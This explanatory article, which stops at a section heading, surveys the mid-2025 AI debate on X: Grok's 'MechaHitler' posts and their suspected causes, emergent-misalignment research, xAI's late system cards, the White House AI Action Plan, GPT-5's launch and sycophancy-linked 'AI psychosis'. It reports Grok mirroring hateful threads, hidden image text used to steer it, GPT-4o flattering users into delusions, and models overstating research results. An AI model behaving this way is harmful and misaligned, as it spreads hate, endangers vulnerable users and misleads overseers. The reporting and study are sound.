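# The AI debate on X, July to September 2025: Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, GPT-5 and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

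## Why did Grok call itself "MechaHitler" on X, and what did AI researchers conclude?

Much of the AI field argued in public in mid-2025 on X, Elon Musk's social network, formerly Twitter. Laboratory staff posted under their own names or pseudonyms that insiders recognised, and argued with safety researchers, investors, officials, critics and ordinary users. The companies paid attention to what was posted. Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that someone at the firm would probably read any viral post about it, and repeated a friend's joke that "this company runs on twitter vibes". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted the passage in TheZvi's *AI #125*.

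On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, along with an order against "woke AI". On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which infuriated many users. Also that month, "AI psychosis" became a common label for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. On 16 September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

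The record is incomplete because xAI deleted many of Grok's posts, which now exist as screenshots or as text copied by newsletter writers. Mowshowitz admits that the examples in TheZvi's *No, Grok, No* are cherry-picked. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected a more systematic sample for *@GROKSET*, with about 1.1 million posts from threads in which Grok took part between March and early October 2025. Their software flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic and none as an identity attack, although the period includes 8 July. They sampled July more thinly than most months, and they warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. Neither the copied posts nor the dataset measures public opinion.

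When a user tags @grok under a post, the bot answers publicly in the thread, often in under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). People had begun using it to settle arguments (Platformer, *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*). Because the answers are public, other users quote a bad one and try to provoke a worse one, and the bot's next reply may draw on everything already in the thread, including its own mistake.

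### From the 4 July update to the apology

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. The replies Czopek checked included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

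That weekend xAI edited Grok's system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a chatbot before it reads the user's message. One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI added that second line on Sunday and removed it on Tuesday, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Users quickly noticed a difference. Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be detrimental, citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. It told another that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood's studios and that critics see their influence as subversive.

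At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed code that feeds the public Grok bot. The next day, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and Grok replied with the antisemitic catchphrase "every damn time", referring to the surname. Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right network Gab, posted that he was delighted. Under his post, someone asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. In other threads, it called itself MechaHitler, the name of a character in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and wrote violent rape fantasies about members of the public.

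xAI stopped the bot's text replies that afternoon, after the new code had been live for 16 hours. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned the following morning, but her departure had reportedly been months in the making, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. On the evening of 9 July Musk launched the next model, Grok 4, in an hour-long demonstration that, as Axios noted in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), never mentioned the episode. The apology came on 12 July, late on Friday night in California.

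### How three lines of instruction could do it

xAI blamed the code change of 7 July, which had pulled "deprecated" instructions back into use. To find the guilty ones, its engineers ran ablations, meaning that they removed pieces of the instructions and watched whether the behaviour went away. They named three lines, which Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a widely read weblog, reproduced in full. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told it to reply "just like a human" and to keep things engaging.

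A language model writes by continuing the text it is given, which for @grok consists of the operator's instructions, the thread and the user's question. Normally the model is trained to comment on a hateful thread with some distance. The second line instead makes the thread's tone something to imitate. The prevailing tone under Torba's post was antisemitic glee, so a reply that reflects it is gleefully antisemitic. The first line weakens the usual reason for holding back, and the third discourages refusals, since they are dull. Once such a reply is in the thread, it becomes part of the tone that the next reply is supposed to match. xAI described much the same process in its apology, which Engadget quoted at length in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said the lines led Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in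 the same thread.

Independent evidence supports this mechanism. Migliarini and colleagues read the toxic replies in their sample and found that in most of them, either a user had asked Grok to play a character or Grok had copied a hostile user's register. Those replies contained far more swearing than bigotry, but they show Grok mirroring users over seven months.

xAI's explanation doesn't account for Grok's remarks about Jewish executives in Hollywood, which came over the holiday weekend, before the code change. Whatever went wrong at 11 p.m. on Monday made an existing problem much worse. xAI also didn't publish its ablation results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each line contributed.

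### Prompt, training or both

Many observers did not believe that a few sentences in a prompt could turn a chatbot into a Nazi. In a comment that Willison added to his post on the subject, Ian Bicking argued that a prompt tweak cannot make other companies' models produce racism and rape fantasies, so the prompt could at most have unlocked behavior that xAI had left possible. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, compared relying on one prompt line to prevent Nazi rhetoric to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. He said a change in training was the more likely cause.

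The New York Times put 41 political questions from the survey organisation NORC to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using the system prompts xAI had applied at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, chiefly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The prompts therefore shifted Grok's politics, though unevenly. This was a mild test, however, because survey questions don't come with a thread full of neo-Nazi posts for the model to imitate.

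Another possible cause was Grok's reliance on X posts. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and posts the results, pointed out that xAI had made a larger change two days before the "MechaHitler" posts, removing instructions to be cautious about X posts and web search results. This change fits the Hollywood answers, in which Grok presented the opinions of unnamed "critics" as substantiated fact, better than the tone-matching line does. It also fits xAI's admission that the bot had become "susceptible to existing X user posts".

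Another possible cause is fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model to change its behaviour. xAI wanted to alter Grok this way. CBS News cited a Business Insider investigation which found that the company had told its human "AI tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the bot's answers. The software engineer Goedecke bet on this explanation in *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*. In this account, a base model has absorbed countless human characters from its training text, and fine-tuning selects a group of them without anyone controlling which traits are grouped together. Training a model to be "somewhat right-wing" may therefore also bring out whatever its training text associates with that. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee Roon similarly wrote on X that, without thousands of tasteful examples of answers to touchy questions, a model forced to the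 right by a prompt becomes a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions".

Researchers call an extreme version of this slide "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it early in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began praising Nazis. An X user, Arthur B, joked that "They must have trained the new Grok on insecure code", then added that he really suspected an attempt to extract an ideology from the accounts around Musk.

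Later experiments support the comparison and roughly match Goedecke's account. The effect depends on what the bad examples imply about the character producing them. When researchers present the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the wider misbehaviour disappears. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists in the model before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and injecting it into an untouched model produced rates of up to 45.4%.

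A second study, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), bears on the dispute over whether Grok's prompt or its training was responsible. It tested models that had acquired a Hitler persona through earlier fine-tuning. With no system prompt, the models identified as Hitler in 31% of cases. Adding "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised that to 69%, and telling them to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying reduced it to zero. These models had received training aimed at the persona, and nobody has shown that Grok had, so the figures are not evidence of what xAI did. But they show that an innocuous line about being entertaining can more than double the rate of a trained behaviour, so Bicking and xAI could both be right.

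### Was the model at fault?

xAI insisted otherwise. The root cause, it wrote in the passage that KOST 103.5 quoted in *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), was "independent of the underlying language model". On the same day Musk posted that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both an insultingly woke Grok and MechaHitler. He had spent several hours on the system prompt, he wrote in the post that Maginative (2025) preserved, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying language model.

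The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because xAI was explaining what set off 16 hours of posts, while Musk was complaining about a general difficulty in steering Grok's politics. Still, if the wrong three sentences are enough to make a model praise Hitler, the model itself has a weakness, and Musk came close to conceding this.

In xAI's favour, users reported that the private version of Grok, which opens in its own tab, behaved normally throughout. If both versions ran on the same model, the trigger must have been in what surrounded the public one. But Walls suspected that xAI had quietly switched the public bot to Grok 4 before that model's launch, because the bot once answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as Elon Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's opinions on contentious subjects. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* builds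 on this, suggesting that a bot which imitates Musk would pick up his prejudices without his sense of where to stop. Nobody has confirmed the early switch. The private tab also had no jeering crowd, which might explain the difference without any change of model.

Most likely, the revived instructions and the hostile threads triggered the posts, and xAI's training or safeguards were too weak to prevent them. No one outside xAI knows how much each factor contributed.

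A screenshot of an appalling Grok reply cannot rule out a set-up because, as TheZvi warned, a message to Grok can carry instructions that readers do not see. That week Pliny the Liberator, a user known for tricking chatbots, found that Grok had tagged him in an unrelated thread. Its post appeared under an image containing hidden text and referred to a trick he had played on it earlier that day. But the evidence for the whole episode does not depend on any single reply, since xAI admitted what had happened, apologised and deleted the posts.

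### Failure or success?

Yudkowsky saw the episode as a gross failure of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. He wrote that if anyone had predicted in 2005 that a company would *accidentally* produce an AI that proclaimed itself MechaHitler, he would have told them they were overdoing the pessimism. James Medlock, a commentator on X, replied: "This strikes me as a case of succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts." He thought the only embarrassment was that Grok had reflected Musk's opinions so bluntly. Yudkowsky called this "over-cynical" and answered that the posts served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions, because they discredited the fight against "woke" AI and alienated powerful people. He added that X had silenced the bot at once.

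On the definition above, Yudkowsky has the better case. xAI would not have switched Grok off, deleted its posts and apologised if it had got what it wanted. Medlock was right about the direction of the change in Grok's behaviour, which xAI had chosen and written into the prompt. Goedecke usefully compares the episode to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, which flattered users to the point of endorsing their delusions. That quality was also intended, but not to that degree.

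It is harder to say what the failure implies for other AI systems. Sarah Constantin, another writer on X, separated two claims that people were conflating, that one company had been careless and that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never do such a thing. She argued that if carelessness explains it all, the lesson is only about xAI, not about alignment. xAI should have known the danger of letting a crowd steer a bot, because Twitter users had baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. A few days later, a fault that nobody had planned or provoked gave better support for the second claim.

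Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the jokes about MechaHitler and in some cases answered "Hitler". Goedecke had warned in a footnote that if Grok searched for itself, it would read that it was a Nazi and might act like one. To fix the problem, xAI added another instruction, which Willison documented on 15 July, telling Grok not to trust third-party sources on questions about its own identity. xAI also added a separate line instructing Grok not to take its views from Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

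The loop started an argument over who was to blame. Some enthusiasts for fast AI development said that "doomers", their name for people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, were making AI dangerous by filling the internet with warnings. The economist Tyler Cowen urged people to stop such talk where future models could read it. Yudkowsky compared this with designing an aeroplane that searches the internet and explodes if anyone has called it unsafe, then blaming the critics. The surname fault showed that what people write about a model can affect its behaviour. But the text that Grok 4 found came mostly from ordinary people laughing at Grok, and urging people to be polite about AI would not have removed it. Developers can fix a model's search instructions but cannot control everything people post online.

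### The missing system card

On 21 July, fourteen senators and two House members, nearly all Democrats, wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They asked what tests xAI runs before it updates Grok and whether those tests had given any warning, and requested answers by 11 August.

Researchers at rival companies had been asking similar questions about Grok 4. AI laboratories usually accompany a major release with a system card, or model card, which describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and risks. xAI had not published one. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and MechaHitler "the smallest problem". He wrote that Grok 4 would give advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its new "companion"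 characters amplified emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, called the launch "reckless". In a post quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, he granted that Google and OpenAI also "have issues" with safety reporting, but said that they at least tested their models and documented the findings.

Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but their central complaint was easy to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had signed commitments to disclose its models' capabilities and risks, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no testing for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so even if the critics had overstated xAI's negligence, he had not answered their charge of secrecy.

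xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The one for its next model, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), followed on 19 September and described safety tests that xAI had run before release. By April 2026, in the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was describing how it trained the model to reason about its refusal policy, and how it used the model to attack itself in search of weaknesses. The habit did not settle into one form. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI gave the primary purpose as detailing what the model can do.

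Microsoft warned cloud customers on its *Grok 4* page that its own evaluations had found the model less aligned than others it sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F. The company fell from fourth place to seventh, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F for current harms, governance and existential safety, and a D for information sharing, the category closest to Barak and Marks's complaints. Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade.

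## Did the White House plan and GPT-5 show that fears of fast AI progress were wrong?

On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, the White House published its AI Action Plan. On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and one of three officials who signed the plan, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

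He was referring to predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. In a rapid take-off, an AI improves itself so quickly that it gets far ahead of all other systems. People arguing about GPT-5 often confused whether AI progress had slowed with whether a take-off would ever happen.

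### What the plan contained

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by claiming that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. To speed up innovation, the plan mainly proposes removing rules. It also tells agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI funding, which could penalise states that regulate. The infrastructure pillar deals largely with electricity and faster permits for data centres and chip factories. Under the third pillar, the government would help companies sell American chips and models to allies, and would enforce export controls on advanced chips more strictly.

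The plan also contained proposals that people worried about AI had not expected. Officials conceded that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain a particular output, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). They proposed a research programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, to work out what happens inside AI models (interpretability), control AI systems and make them harder to attack.

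In a section of the third pillar on testing, officials warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", for example in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, would test for these dangers in partnership with developers. In comments for the think tank CNAS (2025) on the plan, Caleb Withers recalled that it had been unclear whether the centre would survive the new administration. Under another section, institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers.

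Trump signed three executive orders the same day, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. One created a programme to export packages of American AI technology. In another, he told agencies to support data-centre projects with loans, grants, tax incentives and faster permits, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*.

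The third order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines broadly enough to cover "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

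Democrats in Congress objected that the order was the opposite of neutral and that it told developers to "align with Trump's ideology or pay the price". The order is milder than they suggested, since it applies only to government purchases and a company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt or specifications. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that the order would change nothing in practice. The risk is in how officials interpret "truthful". Since the order lists "transgenderism" as part of the ideology it opposes, Nick Moran asked on X what a truthful answer about it would be. Mackenzie Arnold replied that stretching truthfulness that far would be "a major overreach", and that the government's guidance should rule it out.

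### Why safety advocates liked it, and why one did not

Expectations for the White House plan had been very low. Trump had made "global AI dominance" official policy, and Vice President Vance had scolded the European Union for the kind of safeguards that the plan now included, as Lawfare noted. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* collected the reactions of safety campaigners, who were mostly relieved. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising". On X, even "Beff Jezos", a pseudonymous advocate of the fastest possible AI development, complimented Dean Ball, who had helped write the plan.

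Mowshowitz explained this agreement by pointing out that safety and speed require many of the same things at the current level of effort. An army or a hospital cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably, so research into reliability helps both people who want to deploy AI quickly and people who fear it. Safety advocates had also lowered their hopes and were comparing the plan with what this administration might otherwise have produced.

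Even admirers of the plan noticed that it does not mention AGI, superintelligence or the possibility of losing control of an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) called this a missed opportunity. Under the plan, the government would build better tests, but companies would not have to submit their models to them.

A commenter named Oliver on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI's dangers, thought the praise for the plan was a serious mistake. In the comments on *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he argued that most of the proposals were vague and had almost no legal force, so officials would interpret them in light of the document's rhetoric, which called for a race. He argued that officials could quietly drop a safety measure that slowed the race and add anything that sped it up. He compared his colleagues to nuclear-war researchers applauding a plan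 to triple the arsenal because it also mentioned iodine supplements.

Mowshowitz first answered that the rhetoric was no worse than what the administration had already been saying. Soon after, in his *The Week in AI Governance*, he still supported the proposals but called the rhetoric terrible. He worried that officials would take praise for the details as approval of the whole approach, including its omission of the worst dangers.

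The government did at least keep the testing proposal. CAISI later arranged with companies to evaluate models before their release. Cybersecurity Dive called this the government's most significant attempt yet to get ahead of security threats from powerful AI. But Oliver was right that the rhetoric would matter, and Sacks's post on 9 August was an early sign of that.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by August 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025). Until GPT-5, each new numbered GPT model had been much larger and much more capable than the last. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as its "smartest, fastest, and most useful model yet", and its presenters spoke several times about progress towards AGI.

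In OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5, a bar chart of scores on a programming test was drawn incorrectly. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning, but its bar was taller than the one for o3, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 69.1%. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup" on X. The mistake was embarrassing but was not evidence of the model's ability, since the printed scores were correct and GPT-5 beat o3 when it was allowed to reason.

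The model router's failure did affect what people saw. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a group of models, some quick and cheap, others slower because they reason at length before answering, and the router is the software that chooses which one answers a message. It was supposed to replace a menu of models that Altman had called a "very confusing mess". On 8 August he explained on X, in a post that Willison copied to his weblog, that "the autoswitcher broke" for part of the previous day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust how it chose between models and to show users which one was answering. He also let paying users go back to GPT-4o, whose removal had caused a separate backlash.

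Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Someone who got an answer from one of its weaker models on the first day could therefore conclude that OpenAI had made no progress. Repairing the router did not satisfy everyone. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman that each earlier generation had been a massive jump, but that the step from four to five "was not noticeably better".

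### What Sacks and Marcus concluded

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces Sacks's post in full. Sacks set out to refute the prediction that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He observed that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, although one company should have been pulling ahead if this were happening. He added that the companies kept overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He also saw the models becoming specialised, with different strengths in personality, coding and mathematics, whereas the theory predicted one model that knew everything. He concluded that the predictions had failed.

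Sacks also argued that forecasts of mass unemployment were as overhyped as AGI, because models could not set their own objectives and people had to prompt them heavily and check their work. He welcomed the competition between five American companies because it made it harder for any one of them, or for a company allied with the state, to control everyone else. He acknowledged that the situation "could change".

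The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He wrote that he was quite pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. Neither man believed that AI had stopped improving, and Sacks praised the "strong improvement" in the models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He was criticizing scaling, the method of improving models by training them with more data and computing power. He told the Financial Times, in a remark quoted in TheZvi's *GPT-5*, that the model was the "central icon of the entire scaling approach" to AGI and that it had failed. Marcus's claim was about the limits of a technique and Sacks's was about the balance between companies, so a person could accept either and reject the other.

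People in Washington soon overlooked the distinction. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, posted that people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure".

### Was GPT-5 a test of scaling?

Mowshowitz replied that people were judging GPT-5 as though OpenAI had used far more computing power to make it, which it had not. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* made the same point and blamed the name, since OpenAI had taught the public to expect a much bigger model with each whole number. Altman said that OpenAI could have built "another giant model" but did not have enough chips to run it for everyone who wanted it, so it made a good model that took less computing power to run. On this account, Marcus was drawing conclusions about the effect of far more computing power from a model that had not been made with it.

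In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, one participant answered this well by suggesting that if OpenAI had spent two years and enormous sums without producing a much larger and better model, perhaps it had tried and failed. Another replied that the necessary data centres were not ready and that OpenAI had better models it had not released. The launch alone could not settle the question. Altman's explanation supports the second participant, though he had an obvious interest in giving it.

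Whether progress seemed to have slowed also depended on which model people compared GPT-5 with. OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4, so GPT-5 looked like a small step from o3 and a very large one from GPT-4. Peter Gostev went back to an early version of GPT-4 and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. Ball, who had just left the White House, wrote that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He thought anyone who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 was "fooling themselves".

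METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offered a measure of progress that does not depend on the names of models. Its staff time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that take from seconds to many hours. They then give AI agents the same tasks and fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a range of uncertainty from roughly one hour to four and a half. This figure refers to how long the tasks take a skilled person, not how long the model works.

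METR had found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its estimate for o3, released less than four months before GPT-5, was about an hour and a half. At the earlier rate, the horizon would have grown from there to a little over two hours by August, almost exactly METR's estimate for GPT-5. This supported Transformer's statement that GPT-5 fitted the exponential trend, although the wide uncertainty in the estimates makes any single model weak evidence.

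The measure probably overstates how useful the models were. METR itself reported that month that agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low quality. This is a good reason not to treat two hours on the chart as two hours of saved labour, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend, since earlier models had the same faults.

Mowshowitz himself considered GPT-5 to be on trend, but he still came to expect AGI slightly later, as he explained in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The two views are consistent, because anyone who had given some weight to a leap above the trend had to give it less once the leap did not come.

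### What happened in 2026

AI progress continued. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A mathematician disputes the credit for the method, but a computer has checked the proof. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. Lance Fortnow described the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

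If AI had stopped improving in August 2025, it would not have produced these results within fifteen months. Marcus's narrower claim, that scaling alone will not lead to AGI, is harder to judge from them, because OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on one problem rather than simply asking a bigger model for the answer.

The same results support Sacks's observation that the leading companies are close together. Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and in November both companies released proofs of another conjecture, open since the 1970s, on the same day. Their products had also kept overtaking each other. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Anthropic had a strong lead in coding agents earlier in the year, until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7. This fits his claim about specialisation less well,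 since OpenAI chose to compete in its rival's speciality. His statement that people must prompt models heavily has held up worst, since Anthropic reported that its model had found the central algorithm of its refutation with no human input.

Even where his premises held, his conclusion does not follow. According to the theory of rapid take-off, if AI becomes able to do most AI research, each improvement may start to speed up the next. Before that point, believers and sceptics should both expect companies with similar methods and chips to stay close together. Their closeness is evidence against anyone who thought the process would start with models as weak as those of 2025, and it will count for more if it lasts as the models get stronger, but it cannot show that the process will never start. Some fears about AI also don't require a single winner, because several evenly matched companies could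 each build a system they cannot control.

Directly testing whether AI can improve AI is more informative than ranking companies. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their scores are poor evidence that they can invent one. Sacks could fairly cite this test against anyone who thinks a take-off has begun. But it covers only one research problem, and coding agents already speed up the work of the people building the next models.

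## Why did users fight for GPT-4o, and how real was "AI psychosis"?

Many of the people who were angry about GPT-5 wanted GPT-4o back, not a cleverer model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. These users missed its warm, encouraging manner, which some critics on X had already spent weeks blaming for the delusions known as "AI psychosis".

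### Geoff Lewis's posts and the feedback loop

On 15 July 2025 Geoff Lewis, managing partner of the investment firm Bedrock and a backer of OpenAI, posted a video on X about a hidden "non-governmental system". He said it had harmed more than 7,000 people and caused 12 deaths. He also posted screenshots of long ChatGPT answers formatted like classified files, and wrote that the chatbot had "independently recognized" the pattern he had found. Wilkins reported in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor…* that Lewis did not answer a request for comment. One podcast host wondered whether the video was performance art. The posts cannot establish anything about Lewis's health or ChatGPT's effect on it.

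They did make "ChatGPT psychosis" a topic in the technology industry, as Wilkins described in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the case contradicted the idea that such psychosis happened only to people "sufficiently low-status that AI companies should be allowed to break them". He assumed a diagnosis that nobody had made publicly. Jackson Doherty, a software engineer, told Sam Altman to "fix your model to stop driving people insane".

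The screenshots resembled entries in the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write horror stories in the form of secret research reports. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, pointed out that the site holds more than 30 million words, so a model trained on it will readily continue in that style if a prompt happens to resemble it. He suggested that Lewis had happened to write such a prompt, been gripped by the answers, and drawn out more of the same with his replies. Cyril Zakka, a doctor who works at the AI company Hugging Face, compared the process to *folie à deux*, in which one person's delusion takes hold in someone close to them. Here the chatbot would be the second person, reflecting the belief back.

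Such a loop needs a sycophantic model, one that agrees with and flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes partly from training, because companies adjust their models towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly even when it is wrong. Suppose a man tells a sycophantic model that strangers seem to be sending him signals, and the model calls this perceptive. He suggests who the strangers might be, and the model supplies them with motives and a history. He takes these details as independent confirmation, although they grew out of his own suggestion, and he believes the idea more firmly when he writes his next message.

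*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for this loop in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers used software to mark every message that endorsed a delusion. They could predict users' delusional messages much better from both sides of the earlier conversation than from the users' messages alone. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest influence over a whole conversation was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, as it tended to keep endorsing a delusion once it had started.

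This is good evidence that the loop exists, but it does not prove that chatbots made these people ill. A worsening illness could have changed both what they typed and how the chatbot answered. The participants came through media contacts or through a support group whose members felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the sample also cannot show how common the problem is.

### Keith Sakata's twelve patients

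In a thread on X that paulogpd copied in *X post*, the psychiatrist Keith Sakata wrote that he had seen 12 people hospitalised in 2025 "after losing touch with reality because of AI". Later in the thread he made a weaker claim. He called AI "the trigger, but not the gun" and wrote that, as far as anyone knew, it "unmasks" psychosis rather than causing it. He added that most of his patients had also been short of sleep, taken drugs or had a mood episode.

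Doctors call a set of patients like this a case series. It can show that something happens and what it looks like, and give other doctors a reason to ask their patients about chatbots. Nobody knows how many people used chatbots as heavily and stayed well, so a rate can't be calculated from these cases. Sakata had no comparison group to show whether the 12 would have fallen ill anyway. A psychiatrist interested in AI will also notice cases that a colleague would miss.

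Even a patient's chat transcripts may not show what caused the psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department in a manic state. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from his conversations with the chatbot, and they attributed the episode to substance use. But the chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could do harm whatever caused the episode.

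"AI psychosis" is still not a recognised diagnosis, as *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out, and researchers have been slow to gather data on it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covered seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual.

### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o and brought it back

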